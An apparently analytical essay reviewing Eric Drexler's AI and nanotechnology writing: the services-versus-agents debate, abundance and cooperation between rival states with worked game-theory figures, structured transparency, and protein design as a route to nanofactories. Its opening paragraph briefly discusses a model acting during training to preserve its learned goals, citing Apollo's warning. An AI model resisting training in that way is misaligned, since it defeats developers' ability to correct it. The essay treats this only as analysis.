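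Apollo's warning matters most here because training may not change a model's goals as its developers intend if the model acts during training to keep them. A habit that a model learns and then acts to preserve could be nearly as hard to remove as a built-in drive. The GLM-5.3 finding suggests that this could happen, but it is not an example of it.

Yudkowsky's argument also does not require a system to have real desires. Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025) explains that he and Nate Soares, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accept that AI lacks wants but argue that people can still reason about it as though it had them. On that view, the question is how a system behaves when something obstructs its task, and an account of how evolution shaped animals cannot settle it.

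### Description and advice

Drexler says in *The Resource Frame* that his opponents carry the heavier burden of proof. They must show that every sufficiently capable AI system becomes a dangerous agent, while he needs only some designs that stay under control. This is a good defence of the claim that people can build AI his way. Fixed models already exist, and Biomni shows that a general model can direct a large collection of specialised tools. But the argument does little to show that people will choose such designs, and a single dangerous system may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

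*Framework for a Hypercapable World* mixes the two claims when Drexler writes that recent developments match the logic he had described. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* defends him as not quite predicting or prescribing, but mainly wanting readers to notice what they could build. That defense fits his recent essays better than the 2019 report, which has a section heading saying that the services model "describes current AI development".

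Whether people should follow Drexler's advice depends on how much of a burden the structure imposes and how much safety it adds. The popularity of agents is evidence about the burden. If customers prefer products that need less supervision, then supervision is a drawback, and Drexler was wrong to suggest in 2019 that general agents offered nothing compelling. Popularity is almost no evidence about safety. To test safety, researchers would have to give the same long projects to a single agent and to an open agency, and compare the serious mistakes that got through. Drexler gives good reasons to expect the open agency to do better, but he doesn't provide such a comparison.

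New Savanna's *The intelligent AI-based instruments of the future* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper in which Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and two colleagues give related advice. They call artificial general intelligence a flawed concept and argue in their title that AI "must embrace specialization". Their call for specialisation suggests that it has not yet prevailed, whereas Drexler's description implies that it has.

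One reader who responded to Drexler in 2023 accepted much of his model but rejected his advice. The reader argued that people will build powerful agents anyway because they are useful, and that a process that stops for proposals and reviews will react too slowly to a hostile agent. Defenders would therefore need trustworthy agents of their own. If that is right, the older research on how to give a single agent safe goals remains necessary, even for people who prefer services.

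In 2019 Drexler could argue that the safer way to build AI was also the natural one. Since then it has become easy to give a general model a goal and access to a computer and let it work on its own. A company that adopts his structure has to keep paying people to read its agents' plans even after the agents have stopped making obvious mistakes, when managers will be most tempted to end the reviews.

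## Abundance as a reason to cooperate

Companies and governments will be quicker to drop human review of AI if they think a rival is about to overtake them. Drexler has long argued that rivals should be less eager to race if technology can make nearly everything plentiful, because people then gain less by fighting over shares and have more to lose by fighting at all. He first made this argument about factories and later applied it to AI.

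### Scarce resources and nanofactories

Drexler had worried about limited resources since his student days. The Foresight Institute's *Lecture by Eric Drexler at Oxford on physical law* reports that he ended the 2011 lecture by asking whether people should prepare for scarcity and conflict or for something radically different.

In *Radical Abundance* (2013), Drexler argued that scarcity was avoidable. The Oxford Martin School's *Don’t count on nanotechnology to find the ‘fix’ for C02 emissions* (2014) quotes his invitation to imagine a world that was "really good at making things", cleanly and cheaply. Nanofactories would mostly use common elements such as carbon, so countries would need far less copper and fewer rare earths. According to The Space Review's *The coming era of atomically precise manufacturing and its implications for space*, this would end most mining and the long supply chains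 that depend on it. The reviewer wondered how miners, shop workers and drivers would then earn a living. Drexler called this problem "catastrophic success", which World Transformed explains as the sudden loss of businesses and jobs to very cheap production.

He applied the idea to international politics in *Nano-solutions for the 21st century* (Drexler and Pamlin, 2013), a report that came out in the same month as the book. Drexler and Pamlin pointed out that governments normally judge a new technology by how well it serves their existing interests. A deep enough change in production would alter those interests. For example, a country that runs on imported oil has reason to care who controls the shipping routes, but it would have much less reason if it made its fuel from sunlight.

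The report describes a series of such substitutions. Cheap solar cells would produce electricity, other machinery would turn the electricity into fuel, and lighter vehicles would need less fuel. Strong carbon materials would replace structural metals. Some scarce elements are hard to replace because of their electronic or magnetic properties, but small amounts could be enough. If each platinum atom in a molecular machine took part in a million operations a second, one gram could help make about ten million tonnes of product a year. High-performance magnets need rare earths, but very small motors can use electric fields instead of magnets.

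Drexler and Pamlin quoted US and Chinese military documents to show that resources already caused tension. The Chinese document, from 2008, warned of growing struggles for "strategic resources, strategic locations and strategic dominance". Nanofactories would help with resources, but they would do little about a disputed island or strait, and nothing about dominance, since only one country can have it.

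The same technology would also make war more dangerous. One gram of material would be enough for a complex mobile device, so a tonne could make a million. Cheap non-lethal weapons might tempt governments to use force more readily. Nuclear weapons need special materials and equipment that inspectors can look for, but researchers were approaching APM by many routes with ordinary materials in ordinary laboratories. A government would find it hard to tell how far a rival had got, and Drexler and Pamlin thought serious misjudgements were inevitable. They recommended that countries develop the technology together, in shared laboratories where each could see what the others were doing.

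Ten years earlier, Drexler had told Smalley that failing to develop the technology in a competitive world would amount to unilateral disarmament. Joint development would also address that worry, if the other countries really joined. But the technology could be developed with ordinary equipment and by many possible routes. This makes a secret race risky, and it would also make it easy for a country to share one laboratory and hide another. In the October 2014 interview notes from GiveWell (2014), Drexler said that APM would make new and powerful weapons possible and that universities might one day need to study its policy problems as they study nuclear policy.

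### The move to AI

By 2018 Drexler expected the abundance to come from AI. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk at a London conference, Drexler (2018) said that AI would at some point be visibly close to explosive growth, and that fast automation would then expand production enormously. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement, after Vilfredo Pareto, if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Drexler coined "Paretotopia" from the same name to describe the range of futures in which every party sees very large gains.

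Drexler wanted policies that would be acceptable to every party, including ones that dislike each other, such as the American military, the Chinese Communist Party and billionaires. The policies would also make the rural poor well off. The rich could stay ahead and build starships, he said, while the world's poorest people would have only orbital spacecraft. He was serious about this, since it would end poverty without asking anyone to give up their wealth ranking.

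By January 2026, Drexler was attributing abundance to what he called "implementation capacity", the ability to design, develop, produce, deploy and adapt complex systems at scale. This is broader than a nanofactory, which can only make products that someone has already designed. AI Prospects now mentions atomically precise fabrication only in a note, as a longer-term possibility.

Drexler's reasoning about incentives hardly changed between 2013 and 2026. In both years he argued that the prospect of plenty weakens the motive for conflict, that a race would be too uncertain to bet on, and that openness between rivals makes cooperation possible. He also kept the phrase "radical abundance". The connection between his early work and his AI writing is clearer here than for automated engineering or restricted machines, where it is largely inferred.

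Drexler calculated in *Nanosystems* what his factories could produce, but he has no comparable calculation for AI. The thousandfold increase in resources shown in his diagrams is an assumption, and AI would still have to produce it through physical things such as mines, power stations and robots. Drexler (2024), in an article also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, gives 3.5 per cent as typical annual growth for the world economy. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes about 200 years. His argument depends on the increase happening fast enough for leaders to weigh all of it in a single decision.

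### How a larger prize changes a gamble

In the 2018 talk Drexler drew a diagram of two parties dividing one unit of resources equally. If the total grows by 50 per cent and one party seizes 90 per cent of it, that party has 1.35 units and the other has 0.15, down from 0.5. If the total grows a thousandfold, even a party left with only 10 per cent has 100 units, 200 times what it started with.

That is why the weaker party might accept a bad bargain. Drexler used diminishing returns to argue that the stronger party should still offer a good one. He measured the value of resources by their logarithm, so each doubling adds the same value, whether a person goes from $100,000 to $200,000 or from $100 million to $200 million.

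The effect is easier to judge with numbers, and the ones that follow are an illustration, not Drexler's own. Suppose each party has one unit now, the total gain on offer is *G* units, and a party that gets a share *s* of the gain has utility

*U* = ln(1 + *sG*).

A party can take a safe half of the gain or gamble on getting 90 per cent. If it loses the gamble, it gains nothing but keeps what it already has. The gamble is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is greater than

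ln(1 + 0.5*G*) / ln(1 + 0.9*G*).

With *G* = 1, that is 0.405/0.642, or about 63 per cent. With *G* = 1,000, it is 6.217/6.804, or about 91 per cent. A leader who was 80 per cent sure of winning would therefore take the gamble when the gain was small and refuse it when the gain was very large, as Drexler's argument requires.

But this assumes the loser gets nothing. If the winner takes 90 per cent and the loser gets 10, losing is much less frightening, and the required chance of winning falls.

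| Total gain (*G*) | Chance of winning needed if the loser gains nothing | Chance needed if the loser still gets 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 57% |
| 10 | 78% | 68% |
| 100 | 87% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 73% |

In the last column the threshold stops rising at about 73 per cent, however large the gain becomes, so the leader with an 80 per cent chance would now gamble at any level of abundance. Abundance was attractive in Drexler's diagram because even the loser does well, but this also makes it safer to be greedy.

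A greedy share also keeps its value as the gain grows. Moving from half of the gain to 90 per cent adds 0.24 to a party's utility when *G* is 1 and 0.59 when *G* is 1,000. This increase shrinks only relative to the value of the fair half, from 58 per cent of it to 9 per cent. Drexler writes in a note in AI Prospects that the marginal utility of a greater share "diminishes", which is true only in this relative sense.

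He acknowledged part of the difficulty in a note to the 2024 article, where he conceded that a plain logarithm gives equal value to every doubling, although most people would care much more about doubling an ordinary income than about doubling a huge windfall. He concluded that his argument applies to a single large step seen from today's position, and not to a series of small ones. His argument is stronger if wants level off faster than a logarithm. With a utility of 1 − 1/(1 + *sG*), for instance, which can never exceed 1, the 73 per cent in the bottom row becomes 90 per cent. Such a function may describe people who want a comfortable life better than it describes leaders who want to be remembered.

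The argument rests mostly on the risk that fighting over the gain could destroy it, which Drexler summed up in 2018 as "greed brings risk". Suppose a party is 90 per cent sure of winning and would get 10 per cent if it lost. With *G* = 1, it should still fight unless the chance of destroying the gain for everyone is above 31 per cent. With *G* = 1,000, a 6 per cent chance is enough to deter it. Abundance makes a large difference here because there is much more to lose.

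If war would also destroy what the parties already have, abundance matters less. If the loser gains nothing and keeps only a tenth of its present wealth, the gamble needs a 92 per cent chance of success when *G* is 1 and 94 per cent when it is 1,000. Countries with nuclear-armed rivals already have that reason for caution, even without AI.

### Rank, power and concentrated gains

Some of the things people fight over, such as being the most powerful country or among the richest tenth of people, cannot become more plentiful. Robin Hanson doubted in 2013 that people made rich by nanotechnology would feel they had enough, and the same doubt applies to AI. Drexler answers that everyone can grow wealthier while keeping the same rank. This should appeal to anyone content with their present rank, but it offers less to a rising power that expects to be first or a leading one that fears losing its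 place.

Drexler does not claim that abundance would end the desire for power over others, which the 2024 article calls "problematic". In a note to *Coercive Cooperation* (2025), he concedes that his figures may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary" and of recovering sacred national soil. He was more confident in the 2018 talk, where he said that fighting over resources in the South China Sea would look absurd once everyone expected great abundance. That is plausible for the oil and fish, but China and its neighbours also disagree about sovereignty there, and a thousand times as much wealth would not settle that dispute.

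Another objection is that a few people or countries may keep the gains. The essay *How to make the future better*, from the research group Forethought, warns that one country or company could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent superiority by grabbing resources in the solar system. *Liberty by Design* warns that automation would make seizing power at home both easier and more rewarding, because a ruler with machines needs less cooperation from soldiers and workers.

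Drexler again replies that greed is risky, because a party that tries to take everything will provoke the others. This argument works between parties strong enough to hit back, such as two nuclear powers. A poor country or an unemployed worker may have nothing to threaten a wealthy state with, and then a fair division depends on goodwill or on institutions built beforehand. His diagrams don't cover this case, since they show two equal parties. Forethought suggests that the United States could credibly commit to sharing benefits and respecting other countries' sovereignty, so that they feel less need to race. Such a promise would have to be hard to withdraw once the United States no longer needed anyone's help.

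### Why wealth does not remove fear

Drexler accepts that a rich country can still fear attack and that a richer neighbour can buy more weapons. Abundance "addresses motivation; it doesn't address security", he writes in AI Prospects. Political scientists call this problem the security dilemma. When one side arms to protect itself, the other cannot be sure that the weapons are only for protection, so it arms too, and both end up less safe.

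In *Coercive Cooperation* he illustrated the problem with a stylised payoff table. If two great powers both cooperate, each gets 95. If one achieves domination, it gets 100 and the other loses 100. If both pursue domination, each faces an uncertain result between those extremes. A state would need a more than 97.5 per cent chance of winning to prefer an all-out contest to shared cooperation.

Drexler concluded that informed and rational states would cooperate if they had confidence in each other. That confidence matters a great deal under his own numbers. Against a cooperative rival, domination is worth 100 and cooperation 95. Against a rival that seeks domination, cooperating means certain defeat, while competing gives some chance of victory. Each side therefore does better by seeking domination whatever the other does, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Reducing a large gain from betrayal to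 five points does not remove the dilemma. Cooperation becomes safe only if a state that tried to break away would be caught before it could win.

### Revealing some facts and hiding others

Drexler proposes catching it through structured transparency, a term he used in the 2018 talk. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) defines this as enforcing agreed rules about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with the knowledge. For example, a bomb-sniffing dog can show that a bag is safe without revealing anything else about its contents.

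Such arrangements are hard to build because information usually comes in bundles. A driver who has to prove her age shows a licence that also gives her name and address. Anyone who sees the licence can copy it, and if an official looks at it on everyone else's behalf, someone has to watch the official. Trask and colleagues say copying can never be fully solved, but they think newer methods can reduce the bundling and the need for a trusted overseer. Secure computation, for example, lets several parties calculate a joint result while each keeps its own data hidden.

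Drexler (2024), in *Security without Dystopia*, lists further controls that designers could combine. An investigator might get only a limited number of queries, which would rule out mass surveillance. Records could be sealed after a set time. Access to the most sensitive material could require keys from several parties. An AI system could search all the data inside a secure boundary and report only specific signs of a threat. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union, though adversaries, let each other inspect missile sites and left their silos visible to satellites.

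Two governments might use these tools to check an agreement on AI. If they agreed to limit the size of training runs, a program that both had examined could go through the records of each side's data centres and report only whether any run had broken the limit. This would protect the designs of the models. The program would not find a data centre missing from the records, and a missile silo is much easier to see from space than the software running on a computer. Verifying an agreement on AI would probably require inspectors and satellites as well as cryptography.

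Drexler acknowledges that larger systems will be more complex, have more ways to fail and require more trust. Others have since proposed related tools. *Defense-favoured coordination* describes secure AI intermediaries with which negotiators could share facts they would never reveal to each other.

### Defences that would arrive last

Knowing what weapons a rival has offers limited reassurance if those weapons would still succeed. Drexler therefore wants countries to use their new productive capacity to build defences on an enormous scale. He cites the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is mildest when defence has the advantage and when each side can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Drexler thinks AI could bring about both conditions.

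Many people expect the opposite. On its blog, CWPS (2025) argues that cheap, precise, AI-guided drones have begun an era in which offence dominates defence. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Ferguson (2026) finds AI's likely effects on arms control and nonproliferation increasingly worrying.

In a note to *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024), Drexler answers that such comparisons assume both sides build about as much offence as defence. If countries deployed vastly more defences, and verified that nobody was building weapons to match, the defences could win even if each one was worse than the weapon it faced. This is a fair reply to an argument that compares drones one against one. But it presupposes the agreement it is meant to support, because factories that can make a million interceptors can make as many attack drones.

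His own forecast poses a timing problem. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Drexler (2025) expects provably secure software to come first, followed by structured transparency and then great productive capacity. Overwhelming defences come last because they depend on everything before them. For some time, then, countries would be able to make new weapons in huge numbers but would not yet have the defences, so attack would be most tempting just when abundance was nearest.

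### Doubt about who would win

Drexler's argument about that period relies on uncertainty. He argues in *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that no government can have good reason to be confident of winning an AI race. Experts disagree about what the next systems will do, and new methods keep changing how much computing power developers need. As AI speeds up its own development, surprises should become more frequent. Governments also know little about what their rivals have stolen. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation discovered in 2023, had been inside critical American infrastructure for years.

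In terms of the gambles above, he is saying that nobody can know their chance of winning is anywhere near 90 per cent. That is a strong reason for a careful leader to hold back, but a much weaker one for leaders who overestimate their chances, as many have at the start of wars. A government unsure how far behind it is may also decide to spend more on catching up. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, treats as an open question whether the greatest danger comes from the race itself or from the ambiguous period before AI reaches human level.

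Drexler points out that ending the uncertainty could also be dangerous, because a state that came to believe it was losing might strike first. It could set off a nuclear weapon high above the sea off its rival's coast, to destroy the electronics in data centres hundreds of kilometres away without directly killing anyone, and gamble that the retaliation would be no worse. This danger partly conflicts with his case for transparency, since inspections showing that one side was far ahead would remove the doubt restraining both. He noticed the conflict, and wants agreements that also keep some things hidden, which he calls "tailored opacity". Nobody has yet worked out which facts about AI would calm a rival and which would frighten it.

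Drexler expects governments to keep competing until late in the process, and he does not ask them to stop now. As the risks mount, he expects them to turn to plans that analysts have prepared in advance. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* he suggests the shift to defence might take years, or in some scenarios only months. A state that understood the danger sooner could press the other to cooperate, mainly by warning it where the race was leading. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* builds on this idea of coercive cooperation and proposes that states announce in advance what would make them intervene.

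An advantage of waiting is that leaders who are not yet convinced don't have to do anything. But the two sides would then negotiate after years of building weapons and hiding research from each other, and they would have to reach agreement before either became sure it was ahead.

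## What place nanotechnology kept in his AI writing

Drexler's case for cooperation began with nanofactories, but by 2026 he was making it almost without them. Throughout his AI work, he has generally kept atomically precise manufacturing (APM) out of his main argument, though he still thinks it is realistic.

### The two long reports

In January 2015 Drexler talked at length with Open Philanthropy about nanofactories. The AI report he published three months later does not contain the word "nanotechnology", only a reference to "advanced molecular technologies" in the historical note about 1977. The omission is a little surprising, because the appendix is about superintelligent engineering, and he had spent more than thirty years on machines that such a system might design. His examples of engineering specialties are optics, structures and electronics. He writes that superintelligence could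 greatly increase the world's material wealth, but he doesn't say what would produce that wealth.

Nanotechnology is also missing from the preface, introduction, chapter titles and subheadings of the 2019 report. It might have come up in several places, including the chapters on engineering design and biomedical research, and the one on AI capabilities that could give someone a decisive strategic advantage, since Bostrom's takeover scenario had used nanofactories.

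Neither report's argument depended on APM, which may be the whole explanation. But Drexler was also aware of what his audiences would accept. In 2018 he remarked that people could now talk about advanced AI but no longer about advanced nanotechnology. He called this a shift in the "Overton window", the range of ideas that people can voice without seeming unreasonable. He had lectured on nanotechnology in Oxford two years earlier, so the remark isn't literally true. It is more plausible as a description of what AI researchers would take seriously, and he had been giving much the same talk at OpenAI and DeepMind. Their likely reaction would have been a good reason to leave nanofactories out, though he didn't say it was his reason.

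### The March 2024 article

Drexler (2024) returned to nanotechnology in a newsletter article, *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology*, where he wrote that AI had removed a long-standing obstacle to the machines he had proposed in 1981. He began by telling subscribers that they could ignore the rest "for most practical purposes" and that he meant the article as a heads-up, not as a key argument.

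Drexler has since revised it slightly. In the current version, *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he says readers can "largely" set the prospects aside and the article is not a key argument "for now". The new name, "generative nanotechnologies", separates his proposal from the materials research that, in his view, hijacked the word "nanotechnology".

In both versions, Drexler expects medical machines that act on particular cells, spacecraft with a tenth or less of today's mass and cost, and enough clean energy and carbon capture to restore the atmosphere on a "decade time scale". He expects the factories to have high output because a shorter arm moving at the same speed can repeat its motion more often. An arm one metre long whose tip moves at a metre a second takes about a second to cross its reach. At the same speed, an arm 100 nanometres long would make the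 trip ten million times a second. *Nanosystems* assumes a more cautious million operations a second. Each trip carries far less material, but a kilogram of tiny arms could move its own weight in parts ten million times faster than the large arm could move its own.

### Why the strategy can do without nanofactories

Drexler can tell readers to ignore nanotechnology because his strategic argument depends on implementation capacity, whatever its source. The size of the gain affects what a careful leader should do in a gamble between rival powers, but the kind of machine that produces it does not. He expects robotics, ordinary factories and automated research to have broadly similar effects to nanofactories. "AI is pivotal; physical technologies are secondary," he writes. A reader who expects only better robots can therefore reach the same policy conclusions.

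The gain still has to be very large, and some evidence suggests that it could be without molecular machinery. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) describes work by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double in size in a matter of weeks. If each doubling took four weeks, the power supply would grow about a thousandfold in 40 weeks. Drexler's claims about abundance have lacked this kind of calculation, though Binder's design covers only energy and assumes the robots already exist.

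Ordinary machines are a poorer substitute for nanotechnology in other parts of the argument. In 2013 Drexler and Dennis Pamlin expected nanofactories to ease tension between countries, partly because they would use common elements such as carbon. An economy of conventional robots would probably need more copper and rare earths, at least at first, so countries might compete harder for mines before they had less reason to compete.

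Leaving APM out also makes inspection look easier. Drexler's current plan depends on countries being able to check what others are building, and he and Pamlin had warned that APM research would be hard to monitor. If AI has opened the way to nanofactories, they could arrive during the transition he describes, and an agreement that covered only data centres and visible factories would miss them. Negotiators would therefore have to consider APM when deciding what to inspect, even though a reader can safely ignore it when adding up the gains from cooperation. Drexler might answer that so many steps remain that the problem belongs to a later period, but the article doesn't forecast how long those steps would take.

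Drexler probably also relegates APM to the notes to make his case more persuasive, though this is an inference. In a note to his January 2026 framework essay in AI Prospects, he describes atomically precise fabrication as "outside current credibility" but realistic according to physical analysis. He refers readers to the essay "Toward Credible Realism", which he also cites for the idea that exploring credible contingencies prepares people for realistic ones the mainstream does not yet consider. By that reasoning, a government that plans for a great expansion of ordinary industry will be partly ready for nanofactories, even if its officials think them absurd. Leading with the robots would be sensible because officials who reject a claim about nanofactories may reject the rest of the paper too.

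Drexler has continued to promote nanotechnology elsewhere. The blog post *Drexler's Nanotech Software* describes his launch of MSEP.one, an open-source program for designing atomically precise machinery, written by people who have made games professionally. The blogger had the skills to help but was leaning against putting much effort into it. The blogger thought someone would have to outline a path to commercial nanotechnology by the early 2030s to attract investors, and that this might bring the technology before people were ready for it.

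### What AI has unblocked

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the sequence of the chain. Protein designers start with the shape they want and need a sequence that will produce it, and they now use generative models for this. A diffusion model begins with a random arrangement and adjusts it step by step until it resembles a plausible protein with the required features, such as a pocket that fits a chosen molecule. Another program proposes a sequence for that shape, and a structure predictor checks whether the chain should fold as intended. Designers then make the most promising candidates in the laboratory.

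This is the first step on the route Drexler described in 1981, when he wrote that protein design would lead to machinery that could position reactive molecules. The pockets are especially relevant because such machinery has to hold a molecule before placing it. Drexler quotes a 2024 paper by Rohith Krishna and colleagues on the revolution in protein design. Krishna's team built new proteins around chosen small molecules, including heme, the iron-bearing molecule that carries oxygen in blood.

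Protein design remained very difficult until AI made great progress on predicting how natural proteins fold, the problem Drexler had hoped engineers could avoid. The newer design tools borrow heavily from the programs that predict natural folds.

Drexler now speaks of "40 years of disappointing progress" and blames the difficulty of protein design. His emphasis was different in earlier years, when he complained that a false belief that APM was impossible had held back research. The change brings him closer to Richard Jones, who had attributed the delay mainly to the difficulty of the science. More money in the 1990s would have helped, but it could hardly have bought the computers and methods that AlphaFold depends on.

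Protein design supplies parts, but someone still has to combine them into a machine that brings reactive molecules to chosen sites, one after another, with few mistakes. Later machines would then have to lead to the tough, dry machinery of *Nanosystems*. No one has demonstrated these steps. Drexler himself calls the chain of developments long, with "several additional generations of materials and devices" after the protein systems. According to a caption in the original article, the kind of structure shown "can be modeled, but not yet made".

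His boldest technical claim is about those later generations: "Design will again be the bottleneck, and AI will again set the pace." AlphaFold's success is weak evidence for this. AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that experimenters measured over several decades and placed in a public archive. No comparable archive exists for reactions in which a tool presses a molecule against a dry surface, because experimenters have carried out few of them. An AI system would have to calculate the outcomes from physics, or laboratories would have to produce the data first.

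In a note to the original article, Drexler wrote that molecular dynamics software, which simulates moving molecules, "can easily model" mechanically guided chemistry. He later corrected this to "the required nanoscale machinery", a narrower and more accurate claim. In *When Ideas Round to False*, another article in the newsletter, he explains that Newton's laws describe well how molecules move and vibrate, but only quantum chemistry can describe how their atoms bond. The gears and arms are therefore much easier to simulate than the reactions, which were what Smalley and Philip Moriarty doubted. AI can speed up quantum calculations too, but someone would have to check the results against real surfaces, which have defects and stray molecules.

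### Why he thinks scientists dismissed the idea

*When Ideas Round to False* is mainly about why people reject sound ideas. Drexler argues that people drop an idea's conditions as they repeat it, and that the simpler version can be false even if the original was true. In one of his examples, doctors had observed low rates of addiction among selected hospital patients who took opioids briefly under close supervision. People shortened this to the claim that patients in real pain do not get addicted, which encouraged long-term prescribing and contributed to a wave of overdose deaths.

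Drexler thinks a false version of molecular manufacturing discredited his actual proposal, which was to guide chemical reactions by limiting how molecules can move. The popular press described this as building "atom by atom", and then as tiny robots with fingers that stack atoms like toy bricks. Chemists rightly called the robots absurd, but the public took the chemists to mean that no nanoscale machinery could build with atomic precision, although living cells do so all the time. The experts kept refuting the robots without ever examining Drexler's proposal, and they became its most effective opponents.

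Some of the history fits Drexler's account, including the Royal Society's brief treatment of the subject. But journalists did not invent the cartoon alone, since *Engines of Creation* and Ralph Merkle had both described something close to it. Drexler also quotes the 2006 American review on his use of accepted scientific knowledge but leaves out its conclusion that nobody could reliably predict the speed or error rate of his machines.

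Drexler's theory that misunderstanding explains the ridicule of his proposal is hard to refute as he states it, because any critic might have been thinking of the wrong version. People whose ideas are wrong also complain of being misunderstood. The theory does imply that scientists who know the real proposal should think better of it, and that can be checked. Misunderstanding can explain some of the ridicule, but Jones and Moriarty read *Nanosystems* carefully and still had doubts about how hard the machines would be to build.

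Researchers could test this better, and cheaply, by giving one group of chemists a page about fingers that grab atoms and another group a page of the same length about guided molecules. They would then ask both groups whether such a machine could work, how many materials it could make and how often it would fail. If Drexler is right, the second group should be much more favourable on every question. If the second group accepted the principle but expected as few materials and as many failures as the first, the cartoon would explain why people laughed at the idea but not why they declined to fund it.

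### How long the remaining steps would take

By 2026 some AI forecasters mentioned advanced nanotechnology more freely than Drexler did. Epoch AI quotes Ajeya Cotra, who thinks a large population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop molecular nanotechnology, or something equally futuristic, within a year or two of starting to invent things much faster than people can.

The Epoch essay, published in July, accepts that AI could improve very quickly once it automates its own research. It criticizes forecasters for thinking hard about how capable AI will be but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are to build. They assume that the main obstacle is a shortage of brilliant workers. The essay proposes that researchers define one technology precisely, state how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what equipment they control, and then estimate how long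 the job would take. Researchers could start on this without knowing what a superintelligence would be like. If a billion AI workers as good as the best human experts could build a nanofactory in a few years, smarter ones could too. If not, people could at least debate which further abilities would make the difference.

This is exploratory engineering with an AI workforce added. The essay uses Drexler's favourite example, Tsiolkovsky, whose rocket calculations of 1903 came 41 years before a rocket reached space. It concedes that a list including all the failed attempts might look much worse. The essay doesn't name Drexler, but it praises a study by two of his former colleagues at the institute, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, of how humanity could launch self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach.

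Drexler himself does not make such estimates. In *AI Options, not ‘Optimism’*, he says he concentrates on futures in which people have solved a series of difficult problems, and he denies that this makes him an optimist. "Odds are for spectators," he writes, while participants weigh options. His approach is a reasonable way to find out what might be worth attempting, but participants also need some idea of how soon each thing could happen in order to decide what to prepare for first.

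The answer depends on whether AI speeds up laboratory work as well as design, as a rough calculation shows. In 2016 Drexler thought that a few research groups could build a prototype molecular printer in three to five years. Suppose it takes four, half spent on design and half in the laboratory, and that five more generations of machines must follow, each on the same schedule. Apart from the four years, these figures are invented. The six generations would take 24 years. If AI did all the design instantly, they would still take 12, and extra designers would not help, because engineers have to build each generation with the tools of the one before. If robots also made the laboratory work ten times faster, the total would fall to about 14 months, which is within Cotra's year or two.

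Organisations might skip a generation or run thousands of experiments in parallel, which would shorten the wait for nanofactories. An experiment that fails for an unknown reason would lengthen it. The 2024 article has no figures for these effects, so even a reader who accepts that AI will set the pace cannot tell from it whether to expect nanofactories in two years or twenty.

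## How his reputation helped and hindered the reception of his AI work

Drexler once told Scott Alexander that his AI work was getting a mixed reception, as Alexander recalls on Slate Star Codex. At least one reader of his AI essays has held against him the dates he gave in 1995 for when technologies would arrive, though he is more careful now and seldom gives dates. Other readers trust him more because of what he foresaw in the 1980s. His years in nanotechnology could have won him a hearing that a newcomer would not have had, or made his listeners doubt him, but they may have mattered less than how he writes and what he was arguing.

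### The Oxford post and the talks at AI companies

Drexler's work on nanotechnology, including *Engines of Creation* and *Nanosystems*, clearly got him to Oxford. He had not yet published any of his AI reports when he joined Nick Bostrom's programme in 2011.

Drexler also had older links to Bostrom's circle. In *A Double Feature on The Extropians*, Tabarrok (2023) describes a 1990s online group of libertarians and transhumanists (people who hope to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing). He counts Drexler, Bostrom, Robin Hanson, Marvin Minsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky among its prominent members. When he read the group's archived forum, he was surprised by how much of the current debate about AI and existential risk its members had covered in 1996.

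The Extropians' magazine regularly covered nanotechnology, according to the list of contents in Reboil's *Extropy*. It reviewed *Nanosystems* and Drexler's popular 1991 book, and he and Hanson contributed to "Nanarchy", a forum on automated police and defence systems. An interest in molecular machines carried no stigma in this circle, and some of its members later shaped the debate on AI safety.

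The talks at OpenAI and DeepMind are harder to attribute to his reputation in nanotechnology. By the time he spoke at DeepMind, he was a researcher at Bostrom's institute and had been sharing drafts on AI for most of a year, and either fact could explain the invitation. Some of his hosts may have read *Engines* when they were young, as many people in computing did, but that is a guess. Nanotechnology got him the post, which probably helped him get the talks, but the companies might well have invited someone with the same post and drafts who had never written about nanotechnology.

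Funders did seek Drexler out, but mostly about nanotechnology. Open Philanthropy's 2015 interview with him and the workshop that the US Department of Energy supported in 2016 were both mainly about molecular machines. Open Philanthropy later gave grants to the institute, but many other people there worked on AI, so little can be inferred from the grants about its opinion of Drexler's AI reports. None of this is good evidence that his record in nanotechnology attracted funding for his AI work.

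### Hypertext as a credential

*Engines of Creation* has a chapter on a worldwide hypertext network, in which readers would follow links between documents much as they now do on the Web. People in online AI safety forums still bring it up. One, defending Drexler's AI essays, recalled that Drexler had expected such a system within a decade and that hardly anyone else in 1986 had imagined it. Another remembered believing Drexler's mid-1990s date but not expecting the technology to be taking over the world by then.

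The forecast was good, since the Web opened to the public in 1991. It was also easier for Drexler to make than for most people, because he knew engineers who were trying to build such a network. Mark Miller, whom he credited in his 2015 AI report, worked on a hypertext project called Xanadu, and *Extropy* interviewed Miller about it.

Knowing the right engineers helps a forecaster, but it helped Drexler much less with molecular machines, which nobody was close to building. In AI he was again in touch with the people doing the work, which is a better reason to take his reports seriously than the hypertext chapter. The forum reader who cited hypertext was answering an attack on Drexler, so that reader may have thought of it later as a defence, rather than being drawn to the AI essays by it in the first place.

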